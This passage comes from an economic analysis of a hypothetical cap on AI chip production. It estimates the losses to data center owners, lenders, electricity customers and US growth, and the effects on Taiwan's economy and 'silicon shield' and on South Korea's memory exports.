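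Most of this is future leases and purchases, not debt. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, checked the same five companies' filings in July and found $430 billion of borrowing, $821 billion of leases that hadn't started and $829 billion of purchase commitments. A company must repay a loan whatever happens, but it usually pays for a lease only once the building is ready and for a server only once it arrives.

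A production cap would release cloud companies from some contracts that a training pause would leave in force. If a cap stops TSMC from making the chips Alphabet has ordered, Alphabet probably won't have to pay for them, but the owner of a finished building can still demand rent. Under a pause, suppliers could still deliver, so Alphabet would have to pay for both the building and the chips or negotiate its way out.

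Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, equal to four and a half years of capital expenditure at its latest rate. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports another $130.5 billion of leases that hadn't started, and $98.5 billion of guarantees covering other companies' data centers and power equipment.

### Chips, buildings, building sites and power plants

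A cap would affect four kinds of capital very differently. The last column shows what would happen if governments also ordered data centers to switch off their AI chips.

| | Cap alone | Cap with a training pause | Chips switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Worth more | Somewhat more or less than before | Almost worthless |
| Finished buildings without chips | Lose most of their value if the cap lasts | Same, with less hope of a tenant | Same |
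| Half-built sites | Worth their land, grid link and resalable equipment | Same | Less, as full sites close too |
| Power plants and grid links | Keep most of their value where others need power | Slightly less | Less, as existing demand disappears |

Suppose factories would have doubled the world's installed stock of AI chips by the end of next year. A cap that halved their output would leave the stock a quarter smaller. If the price elasticity of demand for computing is 1, the rent on each chip would be a third higher than without the cap. This difference in rent would grow each year, so a buyer might pay twice the old price for a new chip even when rents were up by only a third.

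A pause that removed a third of demand would more than cancel the gain from a cap, leaving rents 11 percent lower than if governments had done nothing. Without a cap, the same pause would lower rents by 33 percent. Owners would also keep their chips longer under a cap.

According to Open Magazine's *AI Investment Collapse Could Expose US Economy to Shock*, the investment bank Jefferies expects the cost of running AI models to fall sharply if the boom collapses, and thinks this could create new demand, as cheap fiber-optic capacity did after the dot-com crash. A training pause might have that effect, but a production cap wouldn't.

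In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was short of powered buildings and could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. A cap would reverse that shortage, leaving powered buildings without enough chips to fill them. Converting an AI data center to other work would waste much of what it cost, because ordinary servers don't need its heavy-duty power and liquid cooling.

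How much data center space would sit empty depends on how fast companies had planned to grow. Suppose they installed 10 gigawatts of AI chips this year and are preparing buildings for 15 gigawatts next year and 22.5 the year after. Under a freeze at this year's level, they would get chips for 20 of those 37.5 gigawatts, leaving 47 percent of the new space empty. Halving production would leave 73 percent empty, and a ban would leave all of it empty. If the freeze limited the number of chips rather than their total power, the empty share would be smaller, because newer chips tend to use more power.

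A short cap would do far less damage. Alphabet expects its data-center assets to last between seven and 40 years. If a $10 billion building stood empty for two years and its owner paid 7 percent annual interest, the delay would cost about $1.4 billion, plus maintenance.

The owner of a half-built data center can at least stop spending. It should finish the building only if the result would be worth more than the remaining cost, however much it has already spent. Poured concrete in a remote field has no resale market, but transformers and generators are in short supply and would be easy to resell unless hundreds of other sites were selling theirs at the same time.

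**Power plants and grid links.** A gas plant that feeds the public grid can sell its electricity to other customers. But many data centers are installing generators on site because the local grid can't supply enough power, and those generators may have no way to sell their output. A grid connection near a city could attract a factory, particularly where new connections take years.

### A half-filled gigawatt

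In August 2025, Jensen Huang put the cost of a 1-gigawatt AI data center at $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia. Bernstein analysts put the total closer to $35 billion, but memory has become much more expensive since then. A working figure of $55 billion includes $35 billion for chips and networking and $20 billion for the building, cooling and power equipment, which is almost exactly Alphabet's split.

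Suppose the building is complete but only half full when a cap begins. The owner has spent $37.5 billion, of which $20 billion went to the building and $17.5 billion to chips. Without the cap, it would have spent another $17.5 billion on chips to fill the rest.

Amazon says its servers pay for themselves in a little under three years. At that rate, the installed half earns about $6 billion a year after running costs. The table applies the changes in rent from the previous example and shows the cash the site would generate from now on, minus the cost of any new chips. It covers chip lives of four and six years, because Jefferies expects AI chips to last three to four years and Alphabet assumes six in its accounts.

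| | Income per year | Total if chips last 4 years | Total if chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, owner fills the site | $12bn | $30.5bn | $54.5bn |
| Cap alone, no more chips arrive | $8bn | $32bn | $48bn |
| Cap with a training pause | $5.3bn | $21.3bn | $32bn |
| Chips switched off | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The cap alone would make the owner $1.5 billion better off if chips last four years and $6.5 billion worse off if they last six. Half of the building would stand empty, but higher rents on the other half would make up for most or all of the loss. If the owner would normally have replaced its chips after four years but kept them for six because of the cap, it would gain more than $1.5 billion.

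The result looks too favorable to the owner for two reasons. First, the table stops when the first chips wear out. Without a cap, the owner could keep refilling the building with new chips, but under a lasting cap it might never get another set. Second, Amazon's contracts for AI capacity run for at least five years, and if they fix the price, its customers would get most of the benefit of higher rents.

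The gains and losses also change if different companies own the chips and the building. A company that rented out its own chips in the full half would gain $8 billion to $12 billion from the cap. A developer that had built the empty half for $10 billion and hadn't signed a tenant could lose most of that money. If it had signed one, the tenant would be paying for the empty space.

### Who would be left with the losses?

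Neoclouds, younger companies that borrow heavily to rent out AI chips, are the most fragile part of the industry. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave made an operating profit of about $52 million and paid about $311 million in interest. It was growing very quickly, and its lenders were counting on that growth. Wachter and Wachter put the combined capital expenditure of four neoclouds and Elon Musk's xAI at $38 billion in 2025, about a tenth of what the five large companies spent.

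A cap alone might help neoclouds whose chips were already running, because the chips serve as collateral for their loans and would rise in value. It would hurt those that had borrowed for buildings but were still waiting for chips. Under a training pause, even data centers already filled with chips could lose their customers. Microsoft and other large companies rent extra capacity from neoclouds, and Ramzanali expects many neoclouds to fail if these customers stop needing it.

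Borrowing has grown very quickly. Myers West reported that big technology companies issued $121 billion of new debt in 2025, and that Morgan Stanley expected AI-related debt issuance worldwide to exceed $500 billion in 2026. Borrowing is clearly rising, but comparing these figures exaggerates the increase because they cover different groups of borrowers.

Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana shows why it can be hard to tell who would lose. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own most of the project, which raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta will rent the site from 2029, at first for four years, with an option to extend the lease to 20 years.

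Meta has committed to only about $12.3 billion of rent for the first lease, less than half the value of the bonds. But if it leaves before the 20 years are up, it must compensate bondholders for losses. Meta thinks such a payment is unlikely and doesn't count it as a liability. A long ban on AI chips would make the payment much more likely, and Meta's shareholders would then bear a loss that seems to fall on Blue Owl's investors and the bondholders.

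Alphabet's guarantees have a similar effect. If a small data-center company can't pay its bills, Alphabet may have to pay them, even though it doesn't own the building. These promises make a chain of bankruptcies less likely as long as Alphabet and Meta stay financially strong, but the two companies could face large claims at the same time as their own growth slowed.

Lenders without such a guarantee are in a worse position. Many are private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying traded bonds. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimated in January 2026 that private credit funds had more than $200 billion in loans to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing a decade earlier. In May the Financial Stability Board, a group of central banks and financial regulators, warned that these funds reveal little about their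 loans and often lend to weaker borrowers.

Ramzanali points out that much of the money in these funds comes from the public, through pension plans, life insurers and retirement accounts. An insurer that holds small shares of many loans could absorb some defaults. The risk is greater if its loans depend on the same few tenants, which is quite likely because OpenAI and a handful of cloud companies rent so much of the space.

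### Electricity customers

Utilities have been building power plants and transmission lines for data centers that don't exist yet. An American utility can usually recover the cost of an approved plant from all its customers, so households may pay if the data center never opens. If a utility built a gas plant for $2.5 billion and recovered 10 percent of the cost each year from a million households, each would owe $250 a year, minus its share of what the plant earned by selling power to others.

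Some regulators have shifted this risk back to the data centers. Since July 2025, large new data centers served by AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The rule would protect households from the cost of an empty data center as long as the company that signed the contract could still pay, but a small developer might go bankrupt.

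A cap could also lower electricity bills in regions short of power, because households would compete with fewer new data centers for existing power plants. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest US grid, estimated that data centers had added more than $9 billion to the cost of reserving power capacity for 2025–26. But bills could rise for customers of a utility that had already built too much.

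### How much of US growth comes from AI investment?

Published estimates of AI-related investment's share of US growth in 2025 range from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths. Ramzanali cites a figure of over 90 percent for the first half. Jefferies put the share at 44 percent for the first three quarters, when AI-related investment rose by $193 billion and GDP rose by $438 billion. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate of about one-fifth for the year to the fourth quarter.

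The high figures are misleading if they ignore imports, because a server made abroad adds as much to imports as to investment and leaves GDP unchanged. In Jefferies' figures, for example, consumer spending accounted for 61 percent of growth, and adding AI investment alone brings the total to 105 percent.

No official figure shows how much the companies' 2026 spending adds to US GDP once imported chips are subtracted, but their budgets allow a rough estimate. Current guidance for the four largest companies, plus Wachter and Wachter's figure for Oracle, puts spending at about $795 billion, $414 billion more than in 2025. The estimate assumes that 80 percent of the increase is spent in the United States, that buildings account for 35 percent of it, the same share as at Alphabet, and that all the equipment is imported. The increase would then add about $116 billion, or 0.4 percent, to US GDP.

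That figure is too low, because Nvidia's large margin counts towards US GDP. If half of the equipment's value is American, the gain is $224 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP. AI investment would then account for between a sixth and a third of US growth if the economy grew by 2.2 percent, as it did in the year to the end of 2025. Part of the increase reflects higher memory prices, which add nothing to real output.

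Under the same assumptions, the table shows the direct cost of a cap in 2027 compared with Wachter and Wachter's forecast of $1.09 trillion in investment. It assumes that chip prices stay constant and that spending on buildings falls in proportion to spending on chips.

| | AI investment in 2027 | Fall from forecast | Direct loss of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | $795bn | $295bn | 0.3–0.5% |
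| Halving | $398bn | $693bn | 0.6–1.2% |
| Ban | $0 | $1,090bn | 0.9–1.8% |

The estimate for a ban is too high, because cloud companies would still buy ordinary servers and Amazon would still build warehouses. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. Under a freeze, AI investment would stop adding to growth but wouldn't fall, so the economy would grow more slowly but not necessarily shrink.

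Falling share prices could do more damage than the missing investment. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth, about the same as the S&P 500's loss in McCluskey's model. Economists often assume that households spend two to four cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. On that basis, annual consumer spending would fall by $400 billion to $800 billion, or 1.2 to 2.5 percent of GDP.

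In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund modeled a much smaller shock than a ban. It expected the world economy to grow by 3.3 percent that year, and estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter lending, would reduce growth by 0.4 percentage points. The scenario assumed that AI had disappointed investors, so it resembles a training pause more than a production cap, under which scarcity rents could offset part of the fall in share prices. But it didn't include a sudden end to orders at the Asian factories that make the chips.

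## How hard would a cap hit Taiwan?

Taiwan's statistics office expects the economy to grow by 13.28 percent in 2026, its fastest rate since 1978. It also expects goods exports to reach $938.6 billion (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026), up from $640 billion in 2025 (Focus Taiwan). The office forecasts GDP per head of $46,767 (黃, *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元*, 2026). Taiwan has about 23.2 million people, so this implies a GDP of roughly $1.09 trillion, with goods exports equal to about 86 percent of it.

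Most of these exports are electronics. In October 2026, Taiwan exported $96.8 billion of goods, including $31.2 billion of chips and $47.6 billion of information, communication and audiovisual products, which include servers. These two groups and other electronic components made up 83 percent of exports, according to 何 (2026), in *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*. The United States bought 34 percent of October's exports. Its share over the first ten months was 31.7 percent, the highest in 36 years.

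### From lost exports to lost GDP

The direct loss of GDP from a cap is roughly:

lost GDP = AI exports as a share of GDP × share of their value added in Taiwan × size of the cut

Taiwan's customs service has no category for AI exports, so the first number has to be an estimate. Exports in the category that contains servers were about $5 billion a month in 2022, before the AI boom, and are $47.6 billion today, so most of today's total probably depends on AI. But the category also includes phones and ordinary computers. Taipei Times (2026) reported that computing products, including servers, made up $18.2 billion of the category's $48.2 billion in January and February. Much of the rest was parts, some of which also go into AI servers.

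If three-quarters of exports in the server category and 30 percent of chip exports depend on AI (the 30 percent is the earlier estimate of AI's share of TSMC's revenue), AI exports were about $45 billion in October, or 47 percent of all exports. The server category was a smaller part of exports early in the year, so 45 percent is a better figure for 2026 as a whole. That is about $420 billion, or 39 percent of GDP.

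Most of the money that customers pay for a Taiwanese AI server goes to other countries, so a ban on AI chips would reduce Taiwan's GDP by less than 39 percent. Suppose Taiwan exports a server for $100. The assembler might pay Nvidia $70 for processors and networking, spend $23 on memory and other parts, and keep $7 for wages, overheads and profit. Nvidia might pay TSMC $9 of its $70, and Taiwanese makers of cooling equipment, power supplies and circuit boards might receive $9 of the $23. Taiwan's share would then be at most $25, since its companies also import some materials.

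Trade figures give a similar result. 卡優新聞網's *經濟成長率大幅上調 今年破13％明年6.51％* (2026) reports the official forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, in which exports rise by $90 billion from a year earlier and imports by $70 billion. If all the additional imports were parts for the additional exports, only 22 percent of the new export value would be added in Taiwan.

The true share could be higher, because some of those imports were factory machines, oil and consumer goods. It could also be lower, because a processor that TSMC makes for Nvidia may go into a server without leaving Taiwan. Customs then records no import, even though most of the processor's price goes to Nvidia in California.

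The table uses a value-added share of 25 percent, which puts AI exports' contribution to GDP at $105 billion a year. TSMC's AI business, with about $56 billion in annual revenue, would account for about half of that. For 2027, the statistics office expects exports to grow by $175 billion, and the table assumes that $140 billion of this comes from AI products. It also assumes that chip prices stay constant and that nobody uses the idle production lines for anything else.

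| Direct loss of GDP | Freeze | Halving | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with 2026 | $0 | $53bn (4.8%) | $105bn (9.7%) |
| Compared with the 2027 forecast | $35bn (3.0%) | $88bn (7.4%) | $140bn (11.9%) |
| Same, if the value-added share is 20% | 2.4% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Same, if the value-added share is 35% | 4.2% | 10.4% | 16.6% |

The office expects growth of 6.51 percent in 2027. On the central estimates, a freeze would reduce that to about 3.3 percent, a good year for most rich countries. A halving would make the economy shrink by 1.4 percent, and a ban would make it shrink by about 6 percent.

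### What the table leaves out

Taiwan could lose less than the table shows if TSMC sold more phone and PC chips. TSMC accounts for about half of Taiwan's AI income, so if other customers filled half of the production lines left idle by the cap, Taiwan's loss from a halving would fall by about a quarter. Server assemblers would probably find it harder to replace their AI business, because ordinary servers sell for much less.

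Higher chip prices could also help Taiwan. If the cap halved production and demand had an elasticity of 1, about $215 billion of what buyers pay Nvidia each year would be scarcity rent. If TSMC captured a quarter of that, it would cover Taiwan's entire direct loss compared with 2026. Who holds the production permits therefore matters as much to Taiwan as how many chips the cap allows. But foreign investors own more than 70 percent of TSMC, so much of TSMC's share of the rent would count towards Taiwan's GDP and then leave the country as dividends.

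On the other hand, the table leaves out the effects of lower spending by people who lose income and of canceled factories. Investment has become a large part of the boom. 黃 reported that it contributed 6.41 percentage points of the 14.39 percent growth in the third quarter of 2026, while net exports contributed 4.84.

The investment figure overstates what Taiwan would lose if companies stopped building, because it includes imported machines. Suppose TSMC spends $40 billion of this year's capital budget in Taiwan and a third of that, $13 billion or 1.2 percent of GDP, goes to local builders and suppliers. A freeze that eliminated half of that local spending would cost Taiwan another 0.6 percent of GDP, mostly in construction.

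### Shares, taxes and the currency

In late 2025, TSMC made up more than 40 percent of the value of Taiwan's main share index. A 50 percent fall in its shares would therefore lower the index by at least 20 percent even if no other share moved. But foreigners would bear most of the loss. If TSMC lost $500 billion in value, Taiwanese investors would lose about $150 billion, including the government, which owns about 6 percent of the company. If Taiwanese households cut their spending by two to four cents for each dollar lost, as in the earlier American example, annual consumption would fall by $3 billion to $6 billion, or 0.3 to 0.6 percent of GDP. The fall in consumption would be larger if shares in Taiwan's other electronics companies also fell, since local investors own a larger portion of many of those companies than they do of TSMC.

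The government would lose tax revenue. On the earlier estimates, TSMC's operating profit would fall by about $24 billion a year if AI chip production were halved and $48 billion if it were banned. At a tax rate of 17 percent, this would cost the government about $4 billion or $8 billion a year, compared with a central government budget of roughly $95 billion. The GDP loss in the table already includes this money, but it still matters because the government would have less to spend when more people needed help.

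A cap would probably weaken the Taiwan dollar. The currency fell 2 percent between July and October 21, 2026, while foreign investors were selling Taiwanese shares, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan GDP Grows 14.36% as AI Demand Lifts Third-Quarter Output* (2026). A weaker currency would help Taiwan's machine and textile exporters but raise the price of oil and gas, nearly all of which Taiwan imports. The central bank could slow the fall, since it still held almost $600 billion of foreign reserves in November. Taiwanese companies would also no longer need dollars to buy Korean memory and Nvidia processors, which would offset some of the pressure from lost exports.

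### Who has gained from the boom?

Most of the people directly hurt by a cap would be people who have done well in the boom. In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturing output grew by 21.4 percent and finance and insurance output by 19 percent, while hotels and restaurants grew by only 1.5 percent. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research also found the gains concentrated among AI suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026). A year earlier, economists at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, had forecast "strong but uneven growth" (Lin, Yueh and colleagues, *2026 Taiwan Economic Forecast*, 2025).

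The electronics industry employs few people relative to its income. OCAC News, a Taiwanese government news service, reported that electronics and communications companies were keen to raise wages but had relatively few workers, while labor-intensive services saw little growth. Taiwan's three main science parks, where most of the chip factories are, employ more than 300,000 people, roughly 3 percent of the workforce. Even if a ban eliminated a third of these jobs and none of the workers found another, unemployment would rise by only about one percentage point. The unemployment rate was 3.36 percent in September, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs (2026). Unemployment would rise much more in Hsinchu, which has the oldest park and where restaurants and the property market depend on engineers' pay.

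Server assembly and parts production provide many more jobs outside the science parks, and these workers may be more vulnerable than TSMC's engineers. An assembler with a profit margin of a few percent can't pay idle workers for long, whereas TSMC could afford to keep nearly all of its staff even if a cap halved AI chip production.

More households depend on the boom now than a year ago. *Macroeconomic Brief* (2025), from the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan, found that domestic demand was weak outside high-tech industries in late 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, household consumption was growing by 5.5 percent a year. Focus Taiwan reported that the statistics office had raised its consumption forecast in August, partly because of a stronger labor market and household gains from the stock market. A cap could therefore reduce the value of a family's savings even if no one in the family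 works in the chip industry.

### Earlier chip downturns

Taiwan's exports have collapsed before, most severely in 2001, after the dot-com crash, and during the financial crisis. The 2023 downturn was milder. It happened because customers had bought too many computers and chips during the pandemic and then had to use up their stocks.

| Year | Goods exports | GDP | Average unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
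| 2001 | −17% | −1.4% | 4.6%, up from 3.0% |
| 2009 | −20% | −1.6% | 5.9%, up from 4.1% |
| 2023 | −10% | +1.1% | 3.5%, down from 3.7% |

A halving would remove about 22 percent of Taiwan's exports, slightly more than the fall in 2009. Taiwan's economy usually grew by 4 to 5 percent a year before the financial crisis, so the 2009 recession left GDP about 6 percent below where normal growth would have put it, close to the estimated 7.4 percent loss from a halving in 2027. The comparison is rough, because exports were a smaller share of GDP in 2009 and products other than electronics also sold badly. A ban would remove 45 percent of exports, which has no modern precedent in Taiwan.

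The chip industry fell much further than the economy. In the first quarter of 2009, TSMC's revenue was 55 percent lower than a year earlier. Many science-park companies put workers on unpaid leave, and TSMC dismissed several hundred people. Its founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive that June, offered to rehire the dismissed workers and raised spending on new factories. Taiwan's exports recovered in 2010, and its GDP grew by about 10 percent.

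The 2023 downturn shows that Taiwan can lose a lot of investment without a recession. Taipei Times (2023) reported that investment fell 14 percent in the third quarter, taking 3.93 percentage points off growth, as companies with uncertain prospects avoided buying equipment. CME Group (2023) still put GDP growth that quarter at 2.32 percent, up from 1.41 percent the quarter before. Households were spending again after the pandemic and companies were importing fewer machines, which helped offset the fall in investment.

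In all three downturns, chip companies could keep investing because they expected demand to return. Under a permanent cap, TSMC would have no reason to expand as Chang did in 2009, and engineers on unpaid leave would have no reason to wait to be called back. But prices fell along with sales in 2001 and 2009, whereas a production cap without a training pause would push AI chip prices up.

### Do chips protect Taiwan?

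Many Taiwanese also see the chip industry as a defense against China, which claims the island and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. The journalist Craig Addison called this protection a "silicon shield" in 2000 and published a book with that title the following year. President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021.

The argument has two parts. The first is that China needs Taiwan's chips, so a war would damage Chinese industry. China and Hong Kong bought $20.4 billion of Taiwanese goods in October 2026, 43 percent more than a year earlier. The second is that the United States and its allies need the chips even more, which gives them a reason to defend Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of global GDP, partly because so many industries would run out of chips.

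This argument faces several objections. China claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, and its leaders may accept very large economic losses to take the island, as Russia's did when they invaded Ukraine. American export controls also weaken the first part of the argument, because they already keep China from buying the best AI chips that TSMC makes. If those chips give the United States a decisive advantage, China might even see stopping their production as a benefit of attacking.

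In 2022, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, software and spare parts. *Broken Nest*, a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in a US Army War College journal, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories if China invaded. But such a threat protects Taiwan only if the factories are an important reason for China to invade.

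The second part of the argument weakens as TSMC builds factories abroad. In 2025 the company raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. Once the United States could make enough advanced chips at home, it would have less economic reason to defend Taiwan, although it might still do so for military reasons or to protect a democracy.

### How a cap would change the shield

A freeze or a halving wouldn't necessarily make the world less dependent on Taiwan, because TSMC would still make nearly all the advanced AI chips and each would be harder to replace. A ban would make Taiwan less important to American AI companies, but TSMC would keep about 70 percent of its present business. Phone and computer makers would still have few other suppliers, and Apple would need TSMC as much as before.

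The greater danger for Taiwan is how governments divide the permitted output among factories. Suppose a halving leaves TSMC with permits for 100,000 wafers of AI chips a year, and its Arizona factories can make 40,000. Taiwan keeps its share if governments cut every factory in proportion, but gets only 60,000 wafers if the United States insists on filling Arizona first. The shield would then weaken much faster than it would without a cap, and Taiwan would lose more GDP. A cap could instead help Taiwan by removing the need for more factories in Arizona.

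A cap might also weaken one reason for China to attack Taiwan. If Chinese leaders feared that American companies would soon build superintelligence with Taiwanese chips, a verified limit on both China and the United States would make an attack on TSMC less attractive. This benefit depends on China trusting the inspections.

Taiwan could have trouble getting a say in the agreement. It isn't a member of the United Nations, and China opposes its joining treaties as a state. The MIRI draft would also give China a veto over equipment sales, and with it power over Taiwan's most important industry. One precedent for including Taiwan is the World Trade Organization, which it joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a name that avoided the question of whether it was a country. Al Ramiah and colleagues' quota plan includes Taiwan among the governments that would set the ceiling, but Taiwan's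 inclusion would be harder to arrange if China were one of them.

### What Taiwan has said about limits

Taiwan's government doesn't appear to have taken a position on an AI chip production cap. But in its November economic forecast, its statistics office listed weaker limits, including wider American export controls on AI and stricter rules for data centers, among the main uncertainties. Tsai Yu-tai, who heads the office's statistics department, said the effect of new American data-center rules was still hard to judge, but that AI equipment remained in short supply (海峡导报's *台当局上修今年GDP增长至13.28%，创48年新高，但岛内不满情绪却在发酵* (2026)).

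The government has been much firmer about where TSMC makes its chips. In September 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips Americans need. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her negotiators had never agreed to such a split and wouldn't. Eric Chu, who then led the main opposition party, called the proposal plunder. Earlier that year, former president Ma Ying-jeou had accused the government of handing TSMC to the United States as a protection fee. Both main parties would probably oppose a cap that moved production from Taiwan to Arizona.

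Taiwan restricts its chip industry when it sees a security reason. It has long required TSMC to keep its newest manufacturing processes at home, and in June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list. These rules limit who gets Taiwan's technology, but not how many chips TSMC can make.

Some residents have tried to limit the industry's growth for local reasons. In 2023, TSMC dropped plans for an advanced factory in Longtan, in northern Taiwan, after landowners protested against losing their homes and farms. During the 2021 drought, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland, partly to save water for chip factories, and paid the farmers for their lost crops. A freeze would ease this competition for land, water and electricity, so some people in Taiwan might support a cap even if they aren't worried about superintelligence.

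## How hard would a cap hit South Korea and the Netherlands?

Most of South Korea's loss would come from lower prices for ordinary memory chips, which a cap on AI chips wouldn't restrict. The Netherlands would lose orders for new chipmaking machines. Its loss would come before South Korea's but would be far smaller relative to the size of its economy.

### South Korea's chip boom

South Korea exported $121.6 billion of goods in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Chips made up $63 billion of that, or 51.8 percent (박 2026, *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*), and accounted for three-quarters of the increase. Other exports grew by 35 percent, but that includes oil products, which rose 87 percent, and computers, a category that includes solid-state drives for AI data centers. Without those two categories, exports other than chips grew by about 17 percent.

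South Korea's exports equal about half its GDP, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Exports of nearly $1.2 trillion this year therefore imply a GDP of roughly $2.3 trillion. Computers, electronics and optical goods, a category that includes chips, made up 20.7 percent of GDP in the first half of 2026, according to 이's *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'* (2026). The average for 2022 to 2025 was 7.5 percent.

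South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, expects the economy to grow by 3.9 percent in 2026 and 4.1 percent in 2027. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts the same growth for 2026 but only 3.3 percent for 2027.

Growth without chips is harder to estimate. In January, Rhee Chang-yong, then governor of South Korea's central bank, said the economy would grow by 1.4 percent in 2026 excluding the information technology sector and 1.8 percent including it (The Korea Times' *Economic growth sans IT sector contribution projected at 1.4% in 2026* (2026)). The boom has since made both forecasts outdated.

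Multiplying an industry's share of GDP by its own growth gives its contribution to GDP growth, which allows a rough update. In May, the central bank assumed that the volume of chip exports would grow by about 10 percent in 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If Semiconductor Export Volume Rises Over 20%, Growth Above 3% Possible*. If electronics output grows at that rate and makes up a fifth of GDP, it contributes 2 of the 4.1 percentage points of GDP growth. The rest of the economy contributes the other 2.1 points, some of it from building chip factories.

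### Why memory isn't like foundry work

TSMC makes chips to order, so a processor designed for Nvidia is no use to Apple. TSMC's prices usually change by a few percent a year. Ordinary memory is closer to a commodity, because a computer maker can often replace a Samsung chip with one from SK Hynix or Micron. When factories produce slightly more memory than buyers want, the price can fall a long way before buyers take the rest.

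Prices also rise quickly when supply is short. 박 reported that the contract price of a standard DRAM chip rose from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November, while the price of a standard flash chip fell 8 percent in the last month. If a cap on AI chips pushed memory prices down, phone and computer makers everywhere would gain at the expense of memory makers.

Park Chang-hyun of the Bank of Korea said at a briefing that higher prices have contributed more to South Korea's boom than higher output has (홍, 2026, *한은 성장률 '확' 높인 이유⋯"IT 제조업 비중 2배 이상 ↑"*). Park added that electronics would probably still make up around 15 percent of GDP if chip prices fell, and that the share would return to last year's 9 percent only under very extreme conditions.

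This makes real GDP a poor guide to what South Korea could lose. Real GDP measures how much a country produces, using prices from an earlier period. If South Korea exports the same number of memory chips at half the price, its real GDP doesn't change, but it earns half as much from them and can buy fewer imports. Statisticians record that loss in a separate measure, real gross domestic income.

### The central bank's bad scenario

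On November 26, the Bank of Korea published an estimate of what would happen if AI investment were delayed, financing became harder and Chinese companies produced more memory, all at once. Memory prices would be 15 percent lower than in its main forecast in 2027 and 51 percent lower in 2028. South Korea's economy would grow 3.4 percent instead of 4.1 percent in 2027, and 2.1 percent instead of 3.0 percent in 2028. Exports would still be above $1 trillion in 2027 and near $900 billion in 2028, according to 홍 (2026), in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"*.

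The scenario resembles a cap fairly closely, since a cap would also reduce demand from AI companies while adding to the supply of ordinary memory. Real GDP would be about 1.6 percent lower by 2028, but the loss of income would be much larger. At November's rate, South Korea exports $756 billion of chips a year. If 90 percent of that is memory, a 51 percent fall in memory prices would cost the country about $350 billion a year, or 15 percent of this year's GDP.

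Park's estimate implies a smaller but still very large fall in GDP. If electronics dropped from 20.7 to 15 percent of GDP while other industries stayed the same size, GDP at current prices would fall by almost 7 percent.

### From fewer AI chips to cheaper memory

The earlier estimate puts SK Hynix's HBM sales at about $47 billion a year. If Samsung sells half as much, South Korea's HBM sales total about $70 billion a year, or 3 percent of GDP. Losing all of that would be serious but manageable. Ordinary DRAM matters more. If flash memory makes up a fifth of South Korea's memory exports, the country exports about $470 billion of ordinary DRAM a year.

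The table shows how far a cap could push down the price of that DRAM. Its figures are based on the earlier estimates of extra supply from idle HBM lines (a sixth after a halving, a third after a ban). They are also based on the assumptions that AI servers use 30 percent of ordinary DRAM, that every memory maker switches its idle lines, and that flash prices don't change. The elasticity is that of demand for ordinary DRAM.

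| | Elasticity | Price of ordinary DRAM | Loss of yearly export income | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1 | −27% | $106bn | 4.6% |
| Halving | 0.5 | −47% | $214bn | 9.3% |
| Ban | 1 | −48% | $211bn | 9.2% |
| Ban | 0.5 | −72% | $367bn | 16% |

Memory buyers tend to respond weakly to price at first, so the rows with an elasticity of 0.5 seem more likely in the first year. Long-term contracts would delay part of the loss. The estimates depend heavily on the 30 percent figure, which is a guess. If AI servers used no ordinary DRAM, a cap that halved production would, at an elasticity of 1, cost South Korea only the $35 billion of lost HBM sales.

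Nearly all of South Korea's lost export income would also be lost GDP, because its memory factories would still run at full capacity under a cap, with the same staff, materials and electricity, but earn less for each chip. In Taiwan, a smaller share of the lost export income would be lost GDP, because most of the price of an AI server goes to foreign suppliers.

These losses look smaller beside the recent gains. Even in the worst case in the table, South Korea would export chips at almost twice the rate of November 2025. Memory prices may also fall by 2028 without any cap, as new factories open in South Korea and China. A cap that began after that would cost South Korea much less.

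A freeze would not immediately reduce HBM sales. But SK Hynix and Samsung are building factories for an HBM market that would stop growing, and they would probably use much of the new space for ordinary memory. Memory prices would then fall sooner than the central bank forecasts. The bank also expects investment in HBM capacity, chip factories and data centers to drive much of next year's growth, so losing some of these projects would reduce growth even before memory prices fell.

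### The 2023 memory slump

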